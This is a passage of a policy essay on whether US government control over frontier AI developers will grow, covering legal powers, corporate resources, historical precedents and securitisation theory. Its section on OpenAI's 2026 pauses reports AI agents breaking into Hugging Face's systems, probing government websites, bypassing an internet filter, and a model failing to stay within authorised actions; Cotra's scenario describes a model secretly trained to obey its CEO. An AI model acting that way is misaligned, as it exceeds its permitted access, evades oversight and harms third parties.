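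How much control the government can gain without ownership depends on its legal powers. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) ranked ten existing powers by how likely the US government was to use them on AI for security reasons. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls ranked highest, while the Defense Production Act, antitrust cases and automatic secrecy for AI research ranked lowest. The ranking left out new laws and wartime powers, which could allow much greater control.

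### The government as a customer

The simplest way for a government to influence a company is to buy from it. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language, according to Lawfare. Under that language, a supplier could not forbid uses that the law allows. A company can refuse these terms if it is willing to lose the contract, so this influence is strongest over firms that depend on the government for much of their income.

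The Constitution also limits officials' power to use contracts as punishment. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish haulier's contract because he had criticised the county. A developer that lost its contracts after a public quarrel with officials could make the same argument, but it would have to show that they were punishing its speech rather than looking for a more accommodating supplier.

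Classified contracts usually require security clearances, which the government has almost complete discretion to grant or refuse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that a review board could not second-guess the reasons for refusing one. A developer that takes on classified work therefore lets officials decide which of its employees can do it. This matters in AI because many researchers are foreign and clearances normally go only to citizens.

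But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produced or controls. It cannot require a company to get security clearances for the people who train an ordinary commercial model. The main exception is nuclear information, which is automatically secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar law for AI very unlikely, partly because many lawyers would consider it unconstitutional. The courts have never settled whether such a law is constitutional. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published the same information.

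### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets the government issue priority orders, which a company must put ahead of its other customers' orders. A company that wilfully refuses one commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Fischer and colleagues thought the act best suited to goods that can run short. The government might use it to make chip companies build specialised chips, or to put its own work first in private data centres. They wrote that it was "difficult to imagine why or how" officials would use these powers for AI software. Five years later the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic accept its terms for military use.

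It is unclear whether the threat was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that it depends on what the government is demanding, and that the act's ambiguities help both sides. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms of sale. An order for more access to an existing model would therefore be fairly easy to defend legally. If the government wants the same model without the company's usage limits, the company can reply that those limits are among its usual terms. The government's case is weakest if it wants the model retrained to stop refusing certain requests, because no such product exists yet and the company could also argue that the government was dictating its speech.

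The act also gives the president no general power to seize a company. The original 1950 version let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. Congress also has to renew the act periodically, which gives presidents a reason to use it carefully. In February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act as a weapon against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*.

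A priority order cannot stop researchers from quitting either. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and although Congress could in theory conscript people, drafted scientists might not do their best work. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to imagine what would happen if the government won such a fight. In this scenario, the company hands over its current model, which falls behind the competition within about three months. It then obeys an order to retrain a newer one, but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior people leave, investors start to worry about politics, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

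The story is fictional, and an industry insider may overestimate how fragile the industry is. Engineers at defence companies do good work under far heavier restrictions. Still, the story raises a real problem for soft nationalisation, which is meant to avoid the drawbacks of a takeover. If coercion drives out staff as surely as a takeover would, the milder methods lose much of their advantage, and the government would do better to pay for cooperation than to order it.

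### Foreign customers and foreign investors

Export controls can restrict what a company does inside the United States. For example, they can stop it from sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee in California, because the law treats that as an export to the employee's country. The government relied on its powers over foreign access when it forced the two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. But export law does not let officials tell a company what to build. Nor does it let them stop a company from serving Americans, unless the company cannot separate its American users from its foreign ones.

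Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging government agencies in court, so a company that objects has to rely mainly on the Constitution. Past rulings on encryption offer some support for such a challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, and held that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court decided in 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech. Model weights are a harder case because they are long lists of numbers that people don't read, while programmers write source code partly for one another to read.

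Investment review gives the government some control over who owns a company. The review committee, CFIUS, can recommend that the president block a purchase or undo one already made. As Fischer and colleagues describe, a 2018 law extended its reach to small foreign stakes that come with access to critical technology. CFIUS has no power over an American company with American investors. Blocking foreign investment also leaves a developer with less money to spend on chips.

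The courts have little say over the president's decision to block a deal, but they require a fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company won the right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to sell its wind farms near a navy site in Oregon. The committee can also approve a deal on far-reaching conditions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a "golden share", which carries vetoes over decisions such as moving the headquarters. A power to keep foreigners out thus became a lasting power over how an American company is run, which is the sort of accumulation Cheng and Katzke have in mind.

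### Antitrust cases as a threat

The historical record suggests that officials rarely use the threat of an antitrust case to make companies cooperate, though it should be a strong incentive because a court can break up a company. O'Keefe (2020), in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, found eleven American cases since 1916 in which security or foreign policy had influenced antitrust enforcement. In only one of them did the government take a harder line with a company for a security reason unrelated to the alleged offence.

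The US government first put off suing United Fruit, which grew bananas in Guatemala, because the company was useful to it against the left-wing Guatemalan government. After a coup removed that government in 1954, US officials wanted to show that they did not work for United Fruit, and the suit went ahead. Concern for security helped companies much more often than it hurt them. In 1984, for example, President Reagan halted an investigation of transatlantic airlines to calm a dispute with Britain.

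O'Keefe also found that security concerns prevailed over economic ones in all four cases between 1940 and 1972 in which the two conflicted, but in only one of the three since. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked the Justice Department to drop its case against the telephone company AT&T because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network, but Reagan let the case continue and the company was broken up. The law also changed in 1978, when the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about engineers' fees, that judges must assess a business practice by its effect on competition. Refusing to sell to the Pentagon does not in itself harm competition, so it is not by itself an antitrust offence.

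Eleven cases is a small sample, and a threat made in private leaves no record. O'Keefe was also working on policy at OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the answer. But the one AI-era example he discusses fits the pattern. In 2019 the Justice Department, with support from the Pentagon, opposed a court order that the Federal Trade Commission had won against the chip designer Qualcomm, arguing that the order would help China dominate 5G mobile networks. The appeals court suspended the order and in 2020 overturned it on competition grounds. Antitrust law seems more useful to the government for rewarding cooperative companies than for punishing uncooperative ones.

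### Tests and shareholdings

The government can already demand some information about AI models. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry, to make developers report the results of their safety tests. Developers did not have to pass those tests before releasing a model. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from 2024, concludes that a full system for tracking and licensing models would almost certainly need new legislation. A president who tried to create one without Congress would face a legal obstacle in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance.

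Even under a new law, companies could object that mandatory reports compel speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined terms such as hate speech. A law requiring companies to report test results would probably be more likely to survive a challenge, because a measured failure rate is closer to a plain fact than a definition of hate speech is.

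The government may get much of what it wants without any legal power. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing and invited developers to give officials early access to new models. The Cairo Review reports that the access was voluntary, but several executives believed the government expected them to provide it. Informal pressure is hard to challenge in court because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest.

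Even a small stake in a company, without votes or vetoes, may give a government informal influence, because executives will hesitate to offend a shareholder that also regulates them. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes a former Federal Trade Commission official who thinks the government's stakes in AI suppliers could give a future president leverage to regulate the industry.

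The best legal precedent is the 2008 rescue of AIG, in which the government took almost 80% of the insurer in return for a loan. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no right to demand shares for a loan, but awarded the former owners nothing, because the company would have gone bankrupt without it. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed their claim because the right to sue belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to. So if a developer's management agrees to hand over shares, its other shareholders may find it very hard to object.

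### The price of taking property

Under the 1952 steel ruling, a president normally needs authority from Congress to seize a developer. The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use. The owners usually cannot stop a lawful seizure and can only sue for the money.

If the government seized an AI company, it would have to pay for more than buildings and chips. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, which would presumably cover model weights. *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) concerned an Omaha laundry that the army took over during the Second World War and later returned. The Court ruled that the government also had to pay for the customers the laundry had lost in the meantime, and a seized AI company would lose customers much faster.

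Regulation is far cheaper than ownership because courts rarely award compensation when a rule merely makes a business less profitable. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had ordered a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, and a customer who had a valuable contract for some of the steel received no compensation. The law protects trade secrets, but the *Monsanto* ruling let the government disclose data that a company had handed over in exchange for a licence, knowing that this might happen. A licensing law could therefore expose a developer's secrets at little cost to the Treasury. Cheng and Katzke argue mostly from politics and practicality, but the law on compensation may be their best argument.

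### How the thesis could fail

The obvious objection to soft nationalisation is that the term is too broad. The government regulates every large industry and buys from most of them. If each new rule for AI counts as partial nationalisation, the prediction was bound to come true, and banks, airlines and drug companies were softly nationalised long ago. Early readers of the essay made much the same complaint, and Cheng and Katzke accepted that the term does not suit measures like monitoring and oversight on their own.

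Control has grown if the government now makes an important decision that a developer used to make, and can enforce it when the developer objects. The number of measures is not a fair test of this. The following observations would distinguish growing control from ordinary regulation.

| Decision | Control is growing | Control is standing still or receding |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Developers must wait for official approval, and officials sometimes refuse it | Officials may test models early, but developers release them when they choose |
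| Training a model | Large training runs need a permit or a government allocation of chips | Developers file reports, or not even that |
| Setting limits on use | Officials change what a model will do for the general public | Officials negotiate terms only for the models they buy |
| Choosing staff | Everyone working on frontier models needs a clearance | Only staff on classified contracts need one |
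| Refusing a demand | Developers that refuse give in or lose in court | Developers refuse and keep their other business |
| Ending a measure | Measures survive a new president and the end of the crisis that prompted them | Governments repeal them or stop enforcing them |

Government control can grow over some decisions about AI while shrinking over others. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which reduced control over testing, but a year later his Pentagon was demanding more say over military use. It would be wrong to conclude from such a period that control had grown overall.

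The thesis also needs a time limit, which Cheng and Katzke did not give. As with the control claim, the period should begin when officials openly describe frontier models as dangerous. If the right-hand column still described the United States several years later, the forecast of soft nationalisation would have failed. It would also fail if the government seized a leading developer before seriously trying anything milder.

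## The case that companies will remain the central actors

There is a good case that companies will go on deciding what AI to build and when to release it, while governments regulate it and buy it. To direct frontier AI, a government would need money, researchers, data centres and the practical knowledge of how to train a model, and companies hold nearly all of these. Aschenbrenner expects a government takeover, and Cheng and Katzke expect a slow build-up of official powers, but all three think governments will end up making more of the important decisions.

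### What the companies have

Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, a doctoral thesis in international relations, records that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, provided most of the American funding for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. Because the field had few other funders, it slumped when officials lost patience. In the late 1980s, for example, DARPA's managers decided that AI was not the "next wave" and cut a $1 billion programme back to the projects of direct military use. Today, cancelling every public AI grant in the country would probably do little to delay the next frontier model.

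Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The money was mainly for data centres and the chips inside them. The nearest public equivalent is government spending on equipment. For fiscal 2026, which ended that September, the Pentagon requested about $205 billion to buy all its weapons and equipment. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and AI, mostly drones, including research as well as purchases. The four companies planned to spend more than three times the Pentagon's equipment request and over fifty times its request for AI and autonomy.

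The comparison somewhat overstates the gap. The companies' figure includes Amazon's warehouses, ordinary cloud servers and buildings in other countries, while the Pentagon's leaves out every other department. The federal government could also spend much more than it has chosen to. It spends about $7 trillion a year in total, so Congress could match the four companies' spending with about a tenth of the budget if it thought the matter urgent enough.

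Governments could not quickly buy the expertise they lack. Leung found that the American state never developed AI expertise comparable to that of companies and universities. The Pentagon responded by turning to companies, and in 2015 it opened an office in Silicon Valley to find commercial technology that the armed forces could use. By 2017 corporate laboratories were publishing twice as many AI papers as government-funded ones. *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018) quotes the description of a talk Leung gave that year, which called private firms "the only prominent actors that have expressed ambitions to develop AGI". A president could quickly announce the same ambition, but would still have to hire people who know why training runs fail, and much of that knowledge isn't written down.

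### How power moved in three older technologies

Leung examined what happens to states, companies and researchers as a *strategic general purpose technology* matures. She used this term for technologies with uses across the whole economy, great commercial value and serious consequences for national security. She divided the life of such a technology into emergence, commercialisation and consolidation. For each phase, she asked what each group wanted, what resources it had, what held it back, and where the groups' interests matched or clashed.

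She scored seven candidate technologies and studied the three with the highest overall scores, all in the United States: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because it has too few uses to count as general purpose, although it is the favourite precedent of people who predict a government takeover.

| As the technology matured | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
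|---|---|---|---|
| Research money moved from the state to firms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state relied more on firms' technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state did more to stop firms spreading the technology abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law constrained firms more tightly | No change, since aviation law was already strict | Yes | Yes |
| Firms faced more public anger for selling to the state | Did not arise | Did not arise | Yes |

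In every case in Leung's thesis, money and skill moved to the companies, which supports the case for their importance. But the state kept the power to make law and generally used it more as the technology matured. Leung therefore predicted that governments would increasingly constrain AI companies, especially through export controls, and she rejected the common view that these companies were too powerful to regulate.

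Leung also gave reasons to doubt that researchers will successfully resist the state. Employees pushed Google out of Project Maven in 2018, but she thought this might prove an exception. The same year, employees and civil liberties campaigners asked Amazon to stop selling face-recognition software to government agencies, and Amazon kept selling it. She expected some firms to refuse defence work and others to accept it, so the state could usually find a supplier.

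The state had more power over aerospace than over the other two industries because aerospace firms depend on government contracts. Even SpaceX, which presents itself as a new kind of company, competes with Boeing and Lockheed Martin for NASA's business. Cryptography firms had plenty of private customers. They won looser export rules in the 1990s and later limited the government's power to make them hand over decrypted data. Frontier AI developers also sell mainly to businesses and the public, so they more closely resemble the cryptography firms, although they need huge data centers and the cryptography firms did not.

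Three cases from one country can't settle much, and Leung's method made them an easy test of her model. She built the model from earlier scholarship and what she called "general intuition", then refined it as she studied the cases, so she was testing it on history she had already used to shape it. Her scoring also shows how hard it is to predict what states will care about. She rated the security relevance of microprocessors as low, and three years later the US government made advanced chips the main target of its AI export controls.

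### Companies as powers in their own right

The firms Leung describes are rich and skilled but still subject to a state. The political scientist Ian Bremmer went further in *The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs. He argued that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right and exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, where they set and enforce rules. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting president's accounts, and Apple, Google and Amazon cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, all without an order from a court or agency.

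Frontier developers have a similar power when they decide what a model will refuse to do for hundreds of millions of people. Still, they have this power because governments tolerate it. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest share sale in history. A developer's data centres also use some country's land and electricity, so a determined government can switch them off.

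The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks that might stop being true. Her brief argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the fact that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software makers already use it to find security holes that other AI systems could exploit, and she expects auditors, police forces and eventually armies to depend on it in the same way.

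For now the leading companies are within a few months of each other, so nobody has to depend on one of them. But if AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive, as Aschenbrenner supposes, the company in front could have a system that no competitor's system could defend against. The government would then have to rely on that system for protection against the system itself. If the company had secretly trained it to obey the chief executive, Cotra writes, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

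Cotra offers this as a warning, and it depends on a fast acceleration that may not happen. She proposes two laws to prevent it. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally, and the other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would check compliance with both. These proposals only make sense if governments can still make companies obey. Governments might lose that power, so her argument gives officials a strong reason to act before they do. A company could overpower a state only if the state failed to notice the danger, or noticed and hesitated. Bostrom's doubts about whether intelligence agencies were paying attention are relevant to the first possibility.

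### Ordinary rules for an ordinary technology

Companies could also stay central because AI may never produce an emergency that would justify a government takeover. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

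The argument depends on treating inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products as separate steps. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric power until owners redesigned whole buildings around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had done well in the company's own tests, partly because one of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

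If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no single model will decide the balance of power as soon as it is trained. Officials would deal with separate AI problems in hospitals, courts and stock markets, each of which already has a regulator. After automated trading contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, for instance, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Governments would have no reason to seize a developer and would gain little from doing so, because the organisations using AI would make most of the important decisions.

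Ordinary regulation can still restrict companies heavily. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali points out that when railways controlled 90% of coal transport, the states and Congress regulated their prices. He suggests similar treatment for the big cloud companies, including rules against favouring some customers and, if necessary, breaking them up. These measures would leave AI in private hands but take some important decisions away from its owners.

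Proponents of the argument about slow adoption acknowledge that it has a gap, because an attacker can use AI without having to reorganise a factory. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their case on misuse rests instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to strengthen defences, for example by paying people to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They think restrictions on models would help for a few months at most, because competitors catch up quickly.

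This is mostly advice, and they are less optimistic about what will happen. Strengthening defences takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they doubt that the US government is good at any of these. An order to an AI company needs only the president. They warn that policymakers who don't invest in defences may be forced into extraordinary measures, and they consider the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk an early example. A weak state may therefore seek control sooner than a capable one, because giving orders to five companies is easier than protecting ten thousand hospitals and schools.

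In a 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues that governments should not control AI. He makes no prediction about whether they will. He says that competing firms discover more than officials can plan, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that companies that depend on official favour learn to please officials instead of customers. He cites Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter put in charge of the board that set American air routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so completely that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer worries most about speech, because a government with influence over AI companies could pressure them to change what their models tell people.

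The essay bears on the forecast in that officials will hold back if they find these arguments convincing. But Thierer wrote it because he saw support for government control growing. He mentions Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company, and reports that Trump officials had discussed taking shares. His argument is also weaker if only two or three companies can afford to build frontier models, because a government would then have little competition to destroy.

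### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

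Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

OpenAI itself made these decisions, which were among the most consequential anyone made about frontier AI that year. They also went against the president's stated wishes. On 26 September, during the training pause, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". This was a public remark, not an order, but if the government had been the central actor, one might expect some sign of it trying to get the training restarted.

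The prospect of state action may still have influenced OpenAI. In June the administration had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so every developer knew the government could do this. Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the leading AI companies since before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and in September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack itself. OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites, which was likely to draw official attention. On 9 September the company asked for mandatory national safety rules, and on the 29th it joined five others in signing a voluntary accord at the White House.

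The timing doesn't show whether fear of the government contributed to the pauses. OpenAI's first pause came before Hawley's inquiry, and the company had other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits, nervous customers and fear of what its models might do next. It might well have done the same under a government with no interest in AI. If fear of the government did contribute, the pauses are weaker evidence of the companies' independence, because a government can influence a decision without asking for it.

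OpenAI could also stop only its own training, while its competitors were free to continue. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its rivals. Halting every developer would require either an agreement among companies that have strong reasons to break it or a government to enforce the halt.

### When dependence becomes a motive

Governments' dependence on companies complicates this case, because dependence often makes a state want control. Shortly before the First World War, the Royal Navy was switching from coal, which Britain had in abundance, to oil, which it had to import. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, did not want to depend on a few oil companies. To reduce this dependence, the British government bought 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, in 1914 and signed a long contract for fuel. It put two directors with a veto on the board but promised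 not to interfere in ordinary business, so it became the majority owner without running the oil industry itself.

In all three of Leung's cases, the state's reliance on companies and its restrictions on them grew together. But she attributes the restrictions to officials' fears of bioterrorism, foreign spies and Chinese competition in space, which they would have had even if the armed forces had bought nothing from the companies. Her evidence shows that the state can restrict companies it depends on, but not that it does so because it depends on them.

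Dependence can also make a government cautious. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would start decommissioning Dragon, at the time the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its major contracts. Neither man carried out his threat, because each could seriously harm the other. Frontier developers are less exposed to cancelled contracts than SpaceX, because the government buys only a small share of what they sell, but this also gives officials fewer mild ways to pressure them.

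Much depends on whether the government can get similar models from several companies. If it can, it needs the industry but no particular company, and it can usually replace a supplier that refuses its terms. In Cotra's scenario, one company pulls so far ahead that the government has no comparable alternative. That company would have more power over the government than any supplier has today, but the government would also have more reason than ever to take it over.

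## The argument that security predictions help to fulfil themselves

Some scholars of international relations think an issue becomes a security issue because influential people call it one and others believe them. The forecasts described so far instead treat AI's importance to national security as a fact that officials will sooner or later notice. If these scholars are right, the writers who predicted that governments would seek control of AI, and the companies that talked in Washington about national survival, may have helped to make the prediction come true.

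### How talk creates a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, first declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, which is often the state but can also be an industry, a national identity or the climate. If an audience of voters, legislators or other officials accepts the claim, the government can take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as suspending civil rights. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) stresses that a declaration is only a "securitizing move" unless an audience accepts it.

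Buzan and his colleagues compared such declarations to making a bet or naming a ship, where saying the words changes the situation. On this view, people who declare a technology a security matter help to make it one. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, yet after September 2001 governments treated only terrorism as a threat to survival. Encryption is an example closer to AI. The American government dropped most of its export limits on encryption by 2000, although the mathematics had not changed.

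The theory recognises limits on what officials can turn into a security issue. The 1998 book lists three conditions that help a declaration succeed: it follows the familiar form of a security warning, the speaker has authority, and the alleged threat has features that make it believable. A warning of invasion, for example, is more believable if there are tanks at the border. Stritzel (2007) criticised the theory as too vague about how its parts fit together, which makes it hard to test. The third condition, for instance, makes the facts about a threat relevant but doesn't specify how much they matter.

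Critics also object to the last step. Floyd notes that scholars have found that governments in liberal democracies do not always take exceptional measures after declaring a threat.

### Two warnings about the predictions

The earliest well-known warning about this in AI was *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considered the risks of describing AI as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought AI researchers had some influence over how people described the technology, and looked for descriptions that would encourage cooperation.

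In slides for a talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) sketched how a race to AGI might begin. AGI was still speculative, but if people came to believe that it was imminent and that the first to build it would gain an unassailable lead, they might behave quite differently from companies competing over ordinary products. The slides include the line "Beliefs matter". A government that wrongly thinks its rival is close to AGI has as much reason to hurry as it would if it were right.

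Anton Leicht made a related argument about policy writers in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), a response to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks and colleagues had published the week before. He complained that *Superintelligence Strategy* and *Situational Awareness* both took for granted that security agencies would soon play a leading part in AI. As a result, he argued, people who work on AI policy were moving from asking whether the agencies should have that role to asking how best to arrange it.

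Leicht thinks several groups gain from making the prediction. Start-ups find it hard to displace a developer with close government ties and expensive security, and firms that sell AI to armies attract investors if everyone expects military spending to rise. Advocates of AI safety hope that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product will accept rules for a strategic one. Other people then rewrite their proposals in the language of security because they expect the prediction to come true, and funders pay for more such work, until officials hear about little else. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few weeks earlier. Leicht's account is plausible, but he offers it as a possibility and does not identify any official who changed a decision because of an essay.

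Leicht also gave reasons to doubt that the outcome was inevitable. The Pentagon spent very little on frontier AI. When President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build data centres for OpenAI, he talked about civilian benefits and hardly mentioned defence. Investors were already paying for progress, and competition kept American companies moving, so the government would gain less from a takeover than it had from taking charge of the atomic bomb. Leicht thought the general-purpose models then available were worth much more to businesses than to armies, which need greater reliability. A takeover would also be expensive and would anger the technology investors in Trump's coalition. Phones, computers and the internet had become very important to states without coming under military control.

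Some of these reasons hold up better than others. Private companies still pay for frontier AI. But the administration's shareholdings suggest that it disliked intervention less than Leicht supposed, and models that can break into other companies' systems plainly have military uses. Leicht acknowledged that an external shock could outweigh all the barriers.

### What companies and policy groups asked for

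Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the most detailed list of examples. The article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it isn't independent of the 2018 warning. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the organisations whose influence the article describes.

In 2017, according to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In terms of the 1998 theory, Altman made a securitising move and the audience rejected it.

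Companies have used the argument most often against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, reports that opponents made similar arguments against a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of antitrust bills and a bill on AI accountability. Congress passed none of them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts how a technology trade group told a Senate hearing in 2023 that too much regulation would undermine the United States.

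It is harder to show that the argument changed the result. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but he gave other reasons in his veto message, chiefly that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His adviser David Sacks said that R1 showed the decision was right. R1 can't have caused the decision, because the Republican platform had promised six months earlier to repeal the order.

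Other groups wanted public money. In January 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (2023), a policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, called for national action plans to keep the United States ahead in a range of technologies. That July Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, told a House committee that the CHIPS and Science Act, which had provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry, was helpful but "piecemeal and slow" (Brown (2023)). In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for a national AI plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in them to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted work.

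Export controls are the best evidence that forecasters influenced policy. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, recommended tighter limits on exports of chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on exports of this equipment and of advanced chips. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes much of the work on these controls to a few officials with ties to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. One of them, Jason Matheny, who helped to write the restrictions, had also worked for the commission and for the Oxford institute of Nick Bostrom, who made the fullest early prediction of state control. These ties don't prove that Bostrom's ideas led to the controls, because governments hire people whose expertise they already want.

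The industry disagreed about chip controls, however. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued for tighter controls. Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to those developers, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology. Both sides appealed to the competition with China. Describing AI as a security matter could help to put it on the government's agenda without settling what the government should do.

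### Why this makes the prediction harder to judge

When an astronomer correctly predicts an eclipse, that is good evidence that the astronomer understands the solar system, because the prediction could not have caused the eclipse. But if a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause a sound bank to fail, so the prediction may come true even if the newspaper's reporters knew nothing about the bank.

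If forecasters can influence whether governments restrict AI, restrictions are weaker evidence that the forecasters understood what drives states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts out giving a 50% chance that they did, and that the probability of restrictions is 80% if they did and 20% if they didn't. Seeing restrictions should then raise that person's confidence in the forecasters to 80%. But if campaigning by the forecasters and the companies would have made restrictions 60% likely even if the forecasters' theory of states was wrong, the same restrictions should raise confidence only to about 57%.

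If governments seek control of AI because models are becoming more capable, officials are likely to seek more control as models improve. If they seek it because people persuaded them to, control could recede when other people get the president's attention.

The problem is most serious for the recognition claim and for export controls, which companies and policy groups openly asked for. It is much less serious for the control claim, because companies usually wanted money, lighter rules at home and restrictions on foreigners, and did not want officials to run them. No developer would have lobbied for the order that took Anthropic's models off the market. Companies may still have contributed to such measures by accident, since an executive who says that AI will decide which country dominates the world gives officials a reason to question whether he should control it.

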